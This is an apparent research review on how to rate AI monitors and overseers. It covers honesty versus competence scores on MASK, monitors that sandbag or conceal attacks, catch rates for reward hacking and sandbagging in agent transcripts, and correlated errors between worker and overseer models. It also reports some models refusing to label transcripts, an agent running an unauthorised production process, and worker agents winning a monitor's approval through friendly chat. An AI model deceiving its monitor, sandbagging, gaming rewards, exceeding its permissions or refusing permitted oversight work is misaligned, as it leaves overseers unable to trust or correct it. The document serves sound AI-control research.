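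Results from 2026 show the same spread. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of about 45% for Code World Model and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's results, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a replication, covers seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with computation, and most of the models followed the earlier trend of lower honesty. Two were clear exceptions, with much higher honesty than the trend predicted and accuracy at or near the top.

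That split suggests that developers' training choices affect honesty a good deal. Experiments that change a model directly are better evidence than comparisons between models, because everything else stays the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three ways of adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs. These adjustments teach the model no new facts, yet they raised the MASK honesty of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were smaller on prompts that pushed the model to invent statistics.

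Honesty may itself be more than one dimension. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports three related measures for Grok 4 and its successor:

| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies on a modified MASK | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Error in stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Answers that shift with the user's opinion | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The newer model lied less and judged its own certainty much better, but it told users what they wanted to hear about as often as before. xAI suggests that it may lie less because it follows instructions better. If so, a gain in ability raised the honesty score, and honesty and ability are less separate than MASK's design implies.

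The grading rules also make a large difference. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, a model no longer counts as lying if it is obviously playing a role and knows it. Under this rule, Grok 4.5 lied in 0.67% of cases and Grok 4.6 in 1.90%. These rates are not comparable to the 27% for Grok 4.20, because both the models and the rule changed. A company that publishes an honesty rating for an overseer needs to publish the grading rule too.

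The opposite complaint is that MASK misses lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found low agreement between MASK's labels and those of a language model that read each whole transcript. The language model often found lies in transcripts that MASK had labelled honest, because the tested model had deceived somebody about a proposition other than the one MASK checked. According to the paper, this is less serious when people use MASK to compare models, since real differences between them should still show.

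It is also uncertain how well a model's honesty score on single questions predicts its behavior as an agent. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK on 12 models and had them play a game in which an imposter must fool the other players. It found no significant link between a model's honesty score and how often it won as the imposter. Twelve models are too few to rule out a link, and winning depends on skill at deceiving as well as willingness. Given this uncertainty, a monitor's honesty is best tested on transcripts like the ones it will read.

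### A mistake or a lie?

MASK can distinguish lies from mistakes because it compares two answers from the same model. A human reviewer usually sees only the monitor's verdict, and a wrong verdict looks the same whether the monitor lied or made a mistake.

A monitor that catches 60% of attacks might recognise 60% of them and report all of those, or recognise every attack and report 60%. Any other recognition and reporting rates whose product is 0.6 would give the same catch rate. Testing the monitor on 10,000 attacks instead of 100 would make the estimated catch rate more precise, but it would not show whether the monitor failed to recognise the missed attacks or failed to report them. This is an identification problem, meaning that different explanations predict the same data.

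The company could use MASK's method and question the monitor again when it has no reason to lie. Suppose the monitor recognises 90 of 100 attacks but reports only 60. If it identifies all 90 under neutral questioning, the company learns that its competence is 90% and that it reports two thirds of the attacks it recognises.

This fails if the monitor also sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, under neutral questioning. A monitor that conceals the same 30 attacks with and without pressure to lie would get 60% for competence and a perfect score for honesty, so it would look more honest than a monitor that conceals them only under pressure. Ren and colleagues define a belief as a consistent answer given without pressure to lie, so a lie that the model tells consistently would count as its belief.

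Other evidence can help:

- **Scores below chance.** A monitor that knows nothing should get about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no cases right. Guessing gets 35 or fewer out of 100 right only about twice in a thousand tests, so a score that low suggests that the monitor knows the answers and is avoiding them. A careful sandbagger would aim for 50.
- **Errors that follow a motive.** The company can show a monitor the same transcripts twice and change only the name of the model that supposedly wrote them. If it misses 10% of attacks under a rival's name and 40% under its own, difficulty cannot explain the gap. Bias without any deliberate lie still could.
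- **A short period of training.** The company can train the monitor on a few dozen correct verdicts. If it then catches far more attacks of kinds that were not in the examples, it probably had the skill already.
- **The model's reasoning.** A written plan to conceal an attack would settle the matter. Code World Model's developers found that MASK honesty scores fell when the grader saw only a model's final response, so a rating also depends on how much of the output the grader reads.

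*Just Ask Jev* (2026) measured how much some of this evidence helps Jev, a detector that estimates the probability that a model has misbehaved. When Jev could compare statements by a small model, Gemma-2-2B, with the model's answers to five questions about its beliefs, it ranked a lie above an honest statement at least 94% of the time. On another test, DeceptionBench, knowing what the model was trying to achieve helped Jev much more than knowing the correct answer. Knowing the goal raised its score on the same ranking measure from 0.926 to 0.976, and adding the correct answer then raised it by only 0.003.

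Some failures are neither mistakes nor lies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model may have had no firm belief to contradict, but it misrepresented how much it knew. A monitor does the same if it confidently calls a transcript clean when it is unsure, and a reviewer who trusts it will not look further.

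Opus 5 was also more accurate overall than Opus 4.8, but made up facts slightly more often. This can happen when a model declines fewer questions. For example, a hypothetical model that goes from 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 declined to 70 right, 25 wrong and 5 declined gives more correct answers and more false ones. Accuracy alone would show only the improvement. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's internal use found no sandbagging, though monitoring can miss cases.

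### What happens when people give two grades

Even if honesty and competence differ, a profile works only if raters can tell them apart. Intelligence analysts have long faced a similar problem. Under the Admiralty code, they grade the source of a report from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if they cannot judge it. They separately grade the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if they cannot judge it. An improbable story from a usually reliable source would get B5.

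In practice, analysts make little use of this freedom. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that the two grades tend to move together, with A usually paired with 1 and B with 2. Samet (1975) also found that people do not treat the two scales as independent, and Irwin and Mandel, in later reviews, consider this a weakness of the system.

Some of the overlap between the two grades is reasonable. Reliable sources send more true reports, so an analyst with no other evidence should expect a B source to be right more often than a D source. The grades fail when they still match despite evidence that the source and the report deserve different ones, because mismatched grades such as B5 and E1 give the reader information that a single grade would not.

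The code does not separate honesty from competence either. A source can be unreliable because it lies or because it is badly informed, and it gets the same letter in both cases. An analyst cannot tell which is the cause from a "D" alone, just as a reviewer cannot tell from a monitor's error rate alone whether the monitor is dishonest or incompetent.

A rater's opinion of one quality can influence their ratings of others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after noticing that officers' ratings of their soldiers on separate qualities agreed too closely to be independent judgements. A reviewer who likes an AI monitor's clear explanations might also rate it as honest, although clear writing is no evidence of honesty.

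### Whether overlapping ratings are still worth having

Research on trust at work offers more evidence that people can tell honesty and competence apart. In 2007, a meta-analysis by Colquitt, Scott and LePine pooled the results of many studies on ability, benevolence and integrity, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had proposed as the grounds of trust. Each was related to trust even after the analysis allowed for the other two. If people had been recording one general impression three times, the second and third ratings should have added very little to the prediction of trust.

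This is compatible with the findings about the Admiralty code, because two ratings can overlap heavily and still carry separate information. Take an invented case in which ratings of ability and integrity correlate at 0.7, and each correlates with trust at 0.6. A standard regression gives each rating a weight of

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.35.

Both ratings therefore contribute, and together they account for 42% of the variation in trust, compared with 36% for either alone. If the correlation between integrity and trust were only 0.42, the same formula would give integrity a weight of zero, and asking about it would not improve the prediction of trust.

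The second rating adds only six percentage points in this example. It matters most in the rare cases where the two ratings disagree, such as when an overseer is competent but dishonest.

The meta-analysis is about trust, though, not trustworthiness. People could base their trust on three distinct impressions and still be wrong about all three.

### Do AI raters keep their criteria apart?

In 2024, Hu, Gao and colleagues tested language models for the halo effect by damaging texts in one respect and checking whether their ratings in other respects fell too. The other ratings did fall, because the models confused the criteria. An AI judge asked for separate marks for honesty and competence may therefore not be measuring them separately.

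One way round this is to give the judge a narrower job. Ren and colleagues found it unreliable to ask a judge directly whether a model's statement matched its belief, so they had the judge extract each answer separately and used a program to compare them. *Just Ask Jev* reports the opposite for its own detector. On MASK's factual examples, a single direct score achieved an F1 (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) of 0.978, against 0.780 for its version of the stepwise method, because errors from the separate steps added up. In both designs, though, the judge had the model's answers to neutral questions as well as its statement under pressure. Having those neutral answers seems to matter more than whether the judge works in one step or several.

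Raters can also be misled by how they get on with the model they are rating. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, had copies of the same model talk to each other and then measured how far one trusted the other. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, and built trust through small talk, a prewritten friendly conversation, or an instruction describing an existing relationship. They then measured trust in three ways:

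- **A questionnaire.** The model answered 18 questions, adapted from a scale for human couples, about its partner's dependability and predictability and its own faith in the partner.
- **Investment games.** The model decided how much of $10, $1,000 or $100,000 to entrust to its partner in 36 games.
- **Persuasion.** The partner tried to change the model's answer to contested questions and to comparisons of politicians.

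After small talk, GPT-4o rated its partner much higher on faith, and Gemini rated its partner higher on both faith and predictability, though neither partner had done anything to earn the higher ratings. Ratings of dependability did not rise significantly for any model.

The persuasion test shows why such unearned trust is a risk. For each question, Buyl and colleagues wrote one challenge per model and reused it word for word, whatever conversation came before. Every way of building trust made the models change their answers more often. A worker agent that chats pleasantly with its monitor might therefore win its approval more often without making a better case.

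Buyl and colleagues then checked whether the measures agreed across 24 versions of the conversations and instructions. Measures of the same kind mostly agreed. The two persuasion tests correlated at 0.88, and the three parts of the questionnaire correlated with each other at 0.34 to 0.64. Between measures of different kinds, 20 of the 21 correlations were negative. Most were small, but faith in the partner and investment at medium stakes correlated at −0.54, so models tended to invest less in the versions where they expressed more faith.

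These correlations describe which approaches raised which measure. They do not show that a model which trusts one partner more on the questionnaire will trust that partner less with money. Each model also talked only to a copy of itself, in a single short session. Still, the correlations are enough to show that a questionnaire is a poor way to find out whether an AI reviewer trusts its monitor too much. A company would learn more by sending the reviewer some wrong verdicts from the monitor and counting how many it accepts.

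## Does skill at overseeing one kind of task carry over to others?

A company can rate an overseer's competence with one score if the models that are best at one kind of checking are best at every kind. Otherwise it needs a separate score for each kind.

When every monitor struggles to spot the same kind of misbehaviour, a company learns where to add human checks, but this doesn't help it choose between monitors. The domain affects that choice only if different models are better in different domains.

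### The case for one competence score

The best evidence for a single score comes from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated how similarly different benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

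The difference between these two figures has only a small effect on choosing between models. Suppose a buyer wants the better of two models on some coding benchmark but has only their mathematics scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that the model with the higher mathematics score will also be better on the coding benchmark about 75% of the time. Using scores from a different coding benchmark instead raises this only to about 80%.

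Statisticians look for a few hidden factors to explain such correlations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component captured about half the variation, and its largest weights were all positive and of similar size. A model that scores high on this component tends to do well across the benchmarks, so researchers call the component a general factor.

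Several analyses from 2026 found an even larger general factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that it explained almost 70% of the variation. The figure was 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and 79.4% in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covered 12 benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid professional work.

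Subject matter makes little difference even within one exam. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A question's subject explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main components. Once the analysis had removed the general factor, two questions from the same subject were hardly more alike than two from different subjects.

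If skill at checking work carries over between tasks the way skill at answering questions does, a company could test its monitors on whichever kind of misbehaviour is easiest to label and expect their ranking to hold for other kinds.

### What the general factor leaves out

Even when a general factor explains 79% of the variation, a model's relative performance can still differ substantially between benchmarks. The remaining 21% corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.21, or about 0.46 times the standard deviation of the scores. A model of average general ability could easily beat two thirds of the other models on one benchmark and only one third on another. Some of the remaining 21% is measurement noise.

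Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component in models' scores, which was only borderline significant. Models that ranked high on it tended to do well on agentic tasks and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. One of the author's colleagues recognised the pattern as "Claude", and the five highest-ranking models were all Claude models. Epoch AI could not distinguish the remaining components from noise.

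Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found more structure in over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They compared six possible arrangements of hidden abilities. A general factor alone scored 0.90 at predicting held-back answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. They also found that when making models larger improves results on one benchmark, results on another can decline.

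Zhu tested directly whether extra factors are useful. He predicted models' scores on each benchmark from their scores on the other eleven, using either one factor or three. Three factors did better on the four professional benchmarks, but the improvement equalled only about 4% of the variation in scores, and one factor did better when he used a different family of prediction methods. Standard statistical tests on the same data had supported keeping one factor.

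The general factor also looks stronger in these studies than it would to a company choosing a monitor, which compares models released within months of each other. A newer model beats one released years earlier on almost any test, and Epoch AI warns that this inflates correlations. When Zhu adjusted scores for release date, the leading factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

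It is also unclear why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

If the general factor is deep, a better model should also be better at recognising a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has trained it to look for, but there is little reason to expect this if the factor is contingent. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent view, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

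### Detecting cheating and deliberate underperformance

Tests of monitors show more directly whether skill at oversight carries over. METR (2025) released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) for such tests. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models doing software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts. The most important kinds of misbehaviour in the set are sandbagging and reward hacking. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score by exploiting the task or its scoring instead of doing the work.

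METR had models read the transcripts in pieces and score them from 0 to 10 for suspicion. It then compared catch rates at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, roughly the most its staff could review during an evaluation. The best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

The comparison needs a fixed false-alarm rate because any monitor can catch more by flagging more. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested how well 22 models detect misbehaviour in question answering, coding and reasoning. It found that the models varied substantially and that fewer missed cases consistently came with more false alarms.

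Hall and Thompson reran METR's test in a pilot, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (October 2026). They were responding to METR's investigation of a hack by a swarm of AI agents. METR had relied heavily on AI to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts the hack left, and warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable. The pilot used two models from the original test, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the false alarm rate again at 5%, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

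OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the pilot, gives a catch rate of 98% on reward hacking for GPT-5, which had been METR's best monitor a year earlier. If that is right, much of the improvement on reward hacking came from differences in how the two teams ran the test rather than from newer models. Chance may also have contributed. METR had only 103 examples of reward hacking, so its figure of 87% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

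Both teams found sandbagging harder to catch than reward hacking, but the examples also differed in how they were produced. The reward hacking happened naturally. METR found no natural cases of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and edited mentions of the instruction out of the model's written reasoning. METR considers many of these examples obvious and expects real sandbagging to be subtler, so the true gap could be wider. The source of test cases can greatly affect results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how testers had generated them.

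What a monitor can see also affects its performance more in some domains than in others. In METR's results, hiding the agent's written reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, though few of those transcripts included any reasoning. It clearly reduced detection of sandbagging, which often leaves no trace in the agent's actions. A company that cannot show its monitor the agent's reasoning should therefore expect the monitor's performance to fall more in some domains than in others.

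Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 produced no catch rate because they refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have got them to do so, but kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Anthropic had found Opus 5 more accurate overall than Opus 4.8, yet of the two only Opus 4.8 labeled the transcripts, which no measure of general ability would have predicted.

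Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case. One reason is that when misbehaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and a monitor catches all 100 but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. That adds 495 false alarms, so only about 17% of the transcripts it flags contain misbehaviour.

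### Severity scores for five kinds of failure

A larger comparison, Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), tested 16 models as monitors on 2,904 transcripts from three datasets. The researchers took real coding sessions and used a model to insert one failure into each. There were five kinds of failure: exposed passwords and keys, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions, and other safety or security problems. The researchers told each monitor which kind to look for and had it score the failure's severity from 1 to 10, not just report whether one occurred.

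Apollo Research compared these scores with reference scores from several models that knew about the inserted failure and graded and corrected one another. The researchers agreed with the reference scores in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. Even so, a monitor does well on this test by agreeing with other language models, which may share its mistakes.

The strongest monitors stayed strong on all five kinds of failure. Opus 4.8 ranked transcripts best overall, with a 0.90 correlation to the reference, and Sonnet 5 was close behind. Unauthorised deletions were easier for nearly every model to score, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most. These differences in difficulty do not change which monitor to choose.

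Weaker monitors were less consistent across kinds of failure. One model's correlation with the reference could vary by up to about 0.15, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse on personal data and ignored instructions than on the other kinds. Apollo Research therefore advises a company that cares mainly about one kind of failure to check monitors on that kind. All five kinds come from coding sessions, so the study cannot show whether a good monitor of coding agents would also be good at spotting other problems, such as fraud by a customer service agent.

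A monitor can rank transcripts correctly but be poorly calibrated, for example by scoring all of them too low. This matters if a company reviews everything above a fixed score. Without extra reasoning, Sonnet 5 missed the reference score by 0.96 points on average and Opus 4.8 by 1.00. A single model's average error could differ by up to about 0.9 points between kinds of failure.

Models also differ in how strictly they score violations. Claude models often recognised a violation but gave it a low score, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were stricter. Apollo Research gives two examples. In one, an agent that was only supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production process, which changed data in ways that were hard to reverse. In the other, an agent saved a website token that was public by design.

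| Monitor | Unauthorised production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If a score of 7 triggered a review, Opus 4.8 would miss the production run despite being the best at ranking. GPT-5.5 would catch it but also raise a false alarm about the token. If a monitor consistently scores too high or too low, a company can correct for this by giving it its own threshold, but it would need a threshold for each kind of failure if the bias varies between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest on these two cases, yet Apollo Research advises against using it alone. A couple of striking examples are therefore a poor basis for rating a monitor.

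Averaging scores from different companies' models also helped, because their biases partly cancelled out. The average of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a correlation of 0.92, slightly higher than Opus 4.8 alone, but cost $0.89 per transcript instead of $0.42.

### How large a difference would change the choice

The monitoring results fit a general oversight skill that carries over between tasks, with some exceptions. For a choice among the strongest models, one competence score would probably give the same result as five. The exceptions matter more to a company that wants a cheap monitor to read every transcript, because weaker models perform less evenly across tasks. They also matter to anyone whose preferred model refuses a task.

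How large an exception has to be depends on how much of the possible harm lies in the domain concerned. Suppose Monitor E catches *a* percentage points more than Monitor F in most domains, but F catches *b* points more in one. Let *w* be the share of expected harm that would come from that one domain if nobody caught anything. At equal false-alarm rates and prices, F prevents more harm if

b > a × (1 − w) / w.

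If E leads by 3 points elsewhere, F needs the following lead:

| Share of harm in the domain | Lead that F needs there |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27 points |
| 25% | 9 points |
| 50% | 3 points |
| 75% | 1 point |

A company whose risks are spread over ten similar domains can therefore ignore all but very large gaps. A blind spot or a refusal would still matter, because a monitor that catches nothing in a domain can easily trail by 80 or 90 points. A company with half its risk in one domain should care about a gap of 3 points, but it could not tell such a gap from chance with only a hundred or so labelled cases.

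## Are AI overseers independent of the models they check?

Two monitors with equally low error rates can differ in how well they check a particular model. A monitor that errs on the same cases as the model it checks will miss that model's mistakes. A monitor may also judge work more leniently if it produced the work itself or would have produced something similar.

### The formula for false agreement

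A disagreement between a worker and its overseer gives a person a reason to investigate a claim, but nothing prompts anyone to check when both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement and show that its rate depends only on the two models' error rates and the correlation between their errors.

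The formula follows from the definition of correlation. For each false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the two error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

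FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The term p₁p₂ is how often both models would accept a false claim if their errors were unrelated. The rest is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Suppose a worker accepts 10% of false claims. Overseer G also accepts 10%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the worker's. Both then accept 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.037, or 3.7%, of false claims. Overseer H accepts 30% of false claims, but its errors are uncorrelated with the worker's, so both accept 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3.0%. Overseer H accepts three times as many false claims as Overseer G but lets fewer of the worker's mistakes through.

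A correlation of just 0.05 would eliminate Overseer H's advantage. The table gives the rate of false agreement with the same worker for other combinations.

| Overseer's error rate | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| 30% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 7.1% | 9.9% |

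The rate of false agreement cannot exceed the lower of the two models' error rates. Gorbett and colleagues point out that for models with error rates of 10% and 5%, it could be anywhere from 0.5%, if their errors are independent, to 5%, if the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors. The two models' accuracy alone therefore leaves a tenfold range of possible rates.

The formula covers only false claims, so it doesn't measure false alarms. An overseer that rejected every claim would never agree with a false one, but it would be useless. A company comparing Overseers G and H therefore also needs to know how many true claims each one rejects.

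### Does a different model family help?

People often seek independence by picking an overseer from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Every model judged claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a film review is positive. This gave 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models.

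They obtained each model's verdict in two ways. First, they asked the model whether the claim was true and measured the probability it gave to "Yes". Second, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. One was a mass-mean probe, which compares the average activity for true and false claims, and the other was a logistic regression.

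The probes, which read a model's internal activity, led to less false agreement than the model's answers did. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the answers to accept the same share of claims as the mass-mean probes, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater accuracy, not greater independence. The p₁p₂ term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

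Pairing models from different families did reduce the correlation between their errors, but it hardly changed false agreement:

| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With logistic probes, false agreement was slightly higher between models from different families than between models from the same family. But two of the families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which put the cross-family pairs at a disadvantage. Among the three larger families, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pairs. With mass-mean probes, false agreement was still about one percentage point lower for cross-family pairs, but this difference was no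 longer statistically significant when only models of similar size were compared.

Suppose a worker and its overseer each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. By the formula, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. An equally accurate overseer from a different model family, with a correlation of 0.26, would lower this to 8.2%. An overseer with the original correlation and an error rate of 15% would lower it to 8.1%. In this example, changing families helps about as much as cutting the overseer's error rate by a quarter.

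A company that knows only who made each model should therefore rank independence below accuracy, and prefer a different family mainly when overseers are about equally accurate, because family is a poor guide to independence. Independence still matters, since removing correlation altogether would have cut false agreement by 41% with mass-mean probes and 48% with logistic probes. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, far more than the difference between same-family and cross-family averages. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring both accuracy and shared errors on data like the data the overseer will see in use.

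False agreement combines accuracy and independence into one number without anyone choosing weights, which supporters of a single score could cite in their favor. However, that number describes a pair of models, so a company would need a separate figure for each worker model that a monitor checks.

The rates may also be higher in practice. Both models in this study judged claims from fixed datasets, whereas a monitor judges what another model wrote. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may correlate more in that case, but they did not test this.

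### Finding shared errors without an answer key

To calculate false agreement, a company has to know which claims are false, and once the models are in use, it usually doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues propose a minimum estimate, called the consistency floor, that needs no answer key. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they have made the same error, and the company can detect it without knowing which claim is false.

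Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim, so that model's answers do not contradict each other.

A company could apply this to monitors by asking in one conversation whether a transcript contains an attack, and in another whether it is free of attacks. If two monitors each answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. The questions have to be true opposites, because if yes could be the right answer to both, the monitors might not have made an error.

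The floor misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip, and prove that, without labels, nobody can distinguish it from two correct verdicts. After they removed the models' bias towards "yes", the floor caught 30% to 78% of false agreement between answers and 5% to 77% of false agreement between probes. Models trained to be consistent rarely contradict themselves, so a low floor can mean that the models share few errors or that the floor misses the errors they share.

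On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their answers were false. Without labels, the floor could prove errors in only 2% to 11%. People can find more errors by reviewing the claims both models accept, starting with those where at least one probe was close to undecided. About 23% of the top tenth of claims in this ranking were false, compared with about 10% of all jointly accepted claims.

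### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

If models' errors became less alike as the models improved, the problem might solve itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the reverse. They first needed a measure of similarity that accurate models would not score highly on merely because both are usually right. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the form

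similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The similarity is 0 if two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher if they agree more. Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and both are wrong on 3.7%. Both are then right on 83.7%, so they agree on 87.4%. Independent models would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The similarity is (0.874 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.3, which is also the correlation between their errors. On yes-or-no questions, the similarity always equals this correlation when the models have equal error rates.

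CAPA adds two refinements for multiple-choice questions. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that models give to each option instead of only their final choices. To calculate observed agreement, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products, and average the result over all questions. If every question has n options, chance agreement is

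p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. With four options and an average of 0.7 for both models, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 would then give a similarity of 0.25.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that using a different model architecture may not be enough to avoid it.

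Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* using a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models from different companies also made highly correlated ones. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

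False agreement can fall even as models' errors become more similar, because better models also make fewer errors. In an invented example, an older worker and overseer each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.2, so they both accept 7.2% of false claims. A newer pair each accept 10%, with a correlation of 0.4, so they both accept 4.6%. Fewer errors get through in total, but the newer overseer is a weaker check on the errors its worker still makes, missing 46% of them, while the older one missed 36% of its worker's errors. People are also less likely to notice the errors that remain.

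### What shared errors do to a judge's scores

Shared errors also distort the scores that judges give. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions. Each judge had to decide whether an answer was correct using only its own knowledge. The researchers also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure their true accuracy and their similarity to each judge.

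All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

Similar models might have scored higher just because they were more accurate. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It was generally weaker for larger judges. They caution that these are correlations, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to a judge without also harming its abilities. (The same paper reports that a stronger model learns more from a weaker one's labels when their errors differ.)

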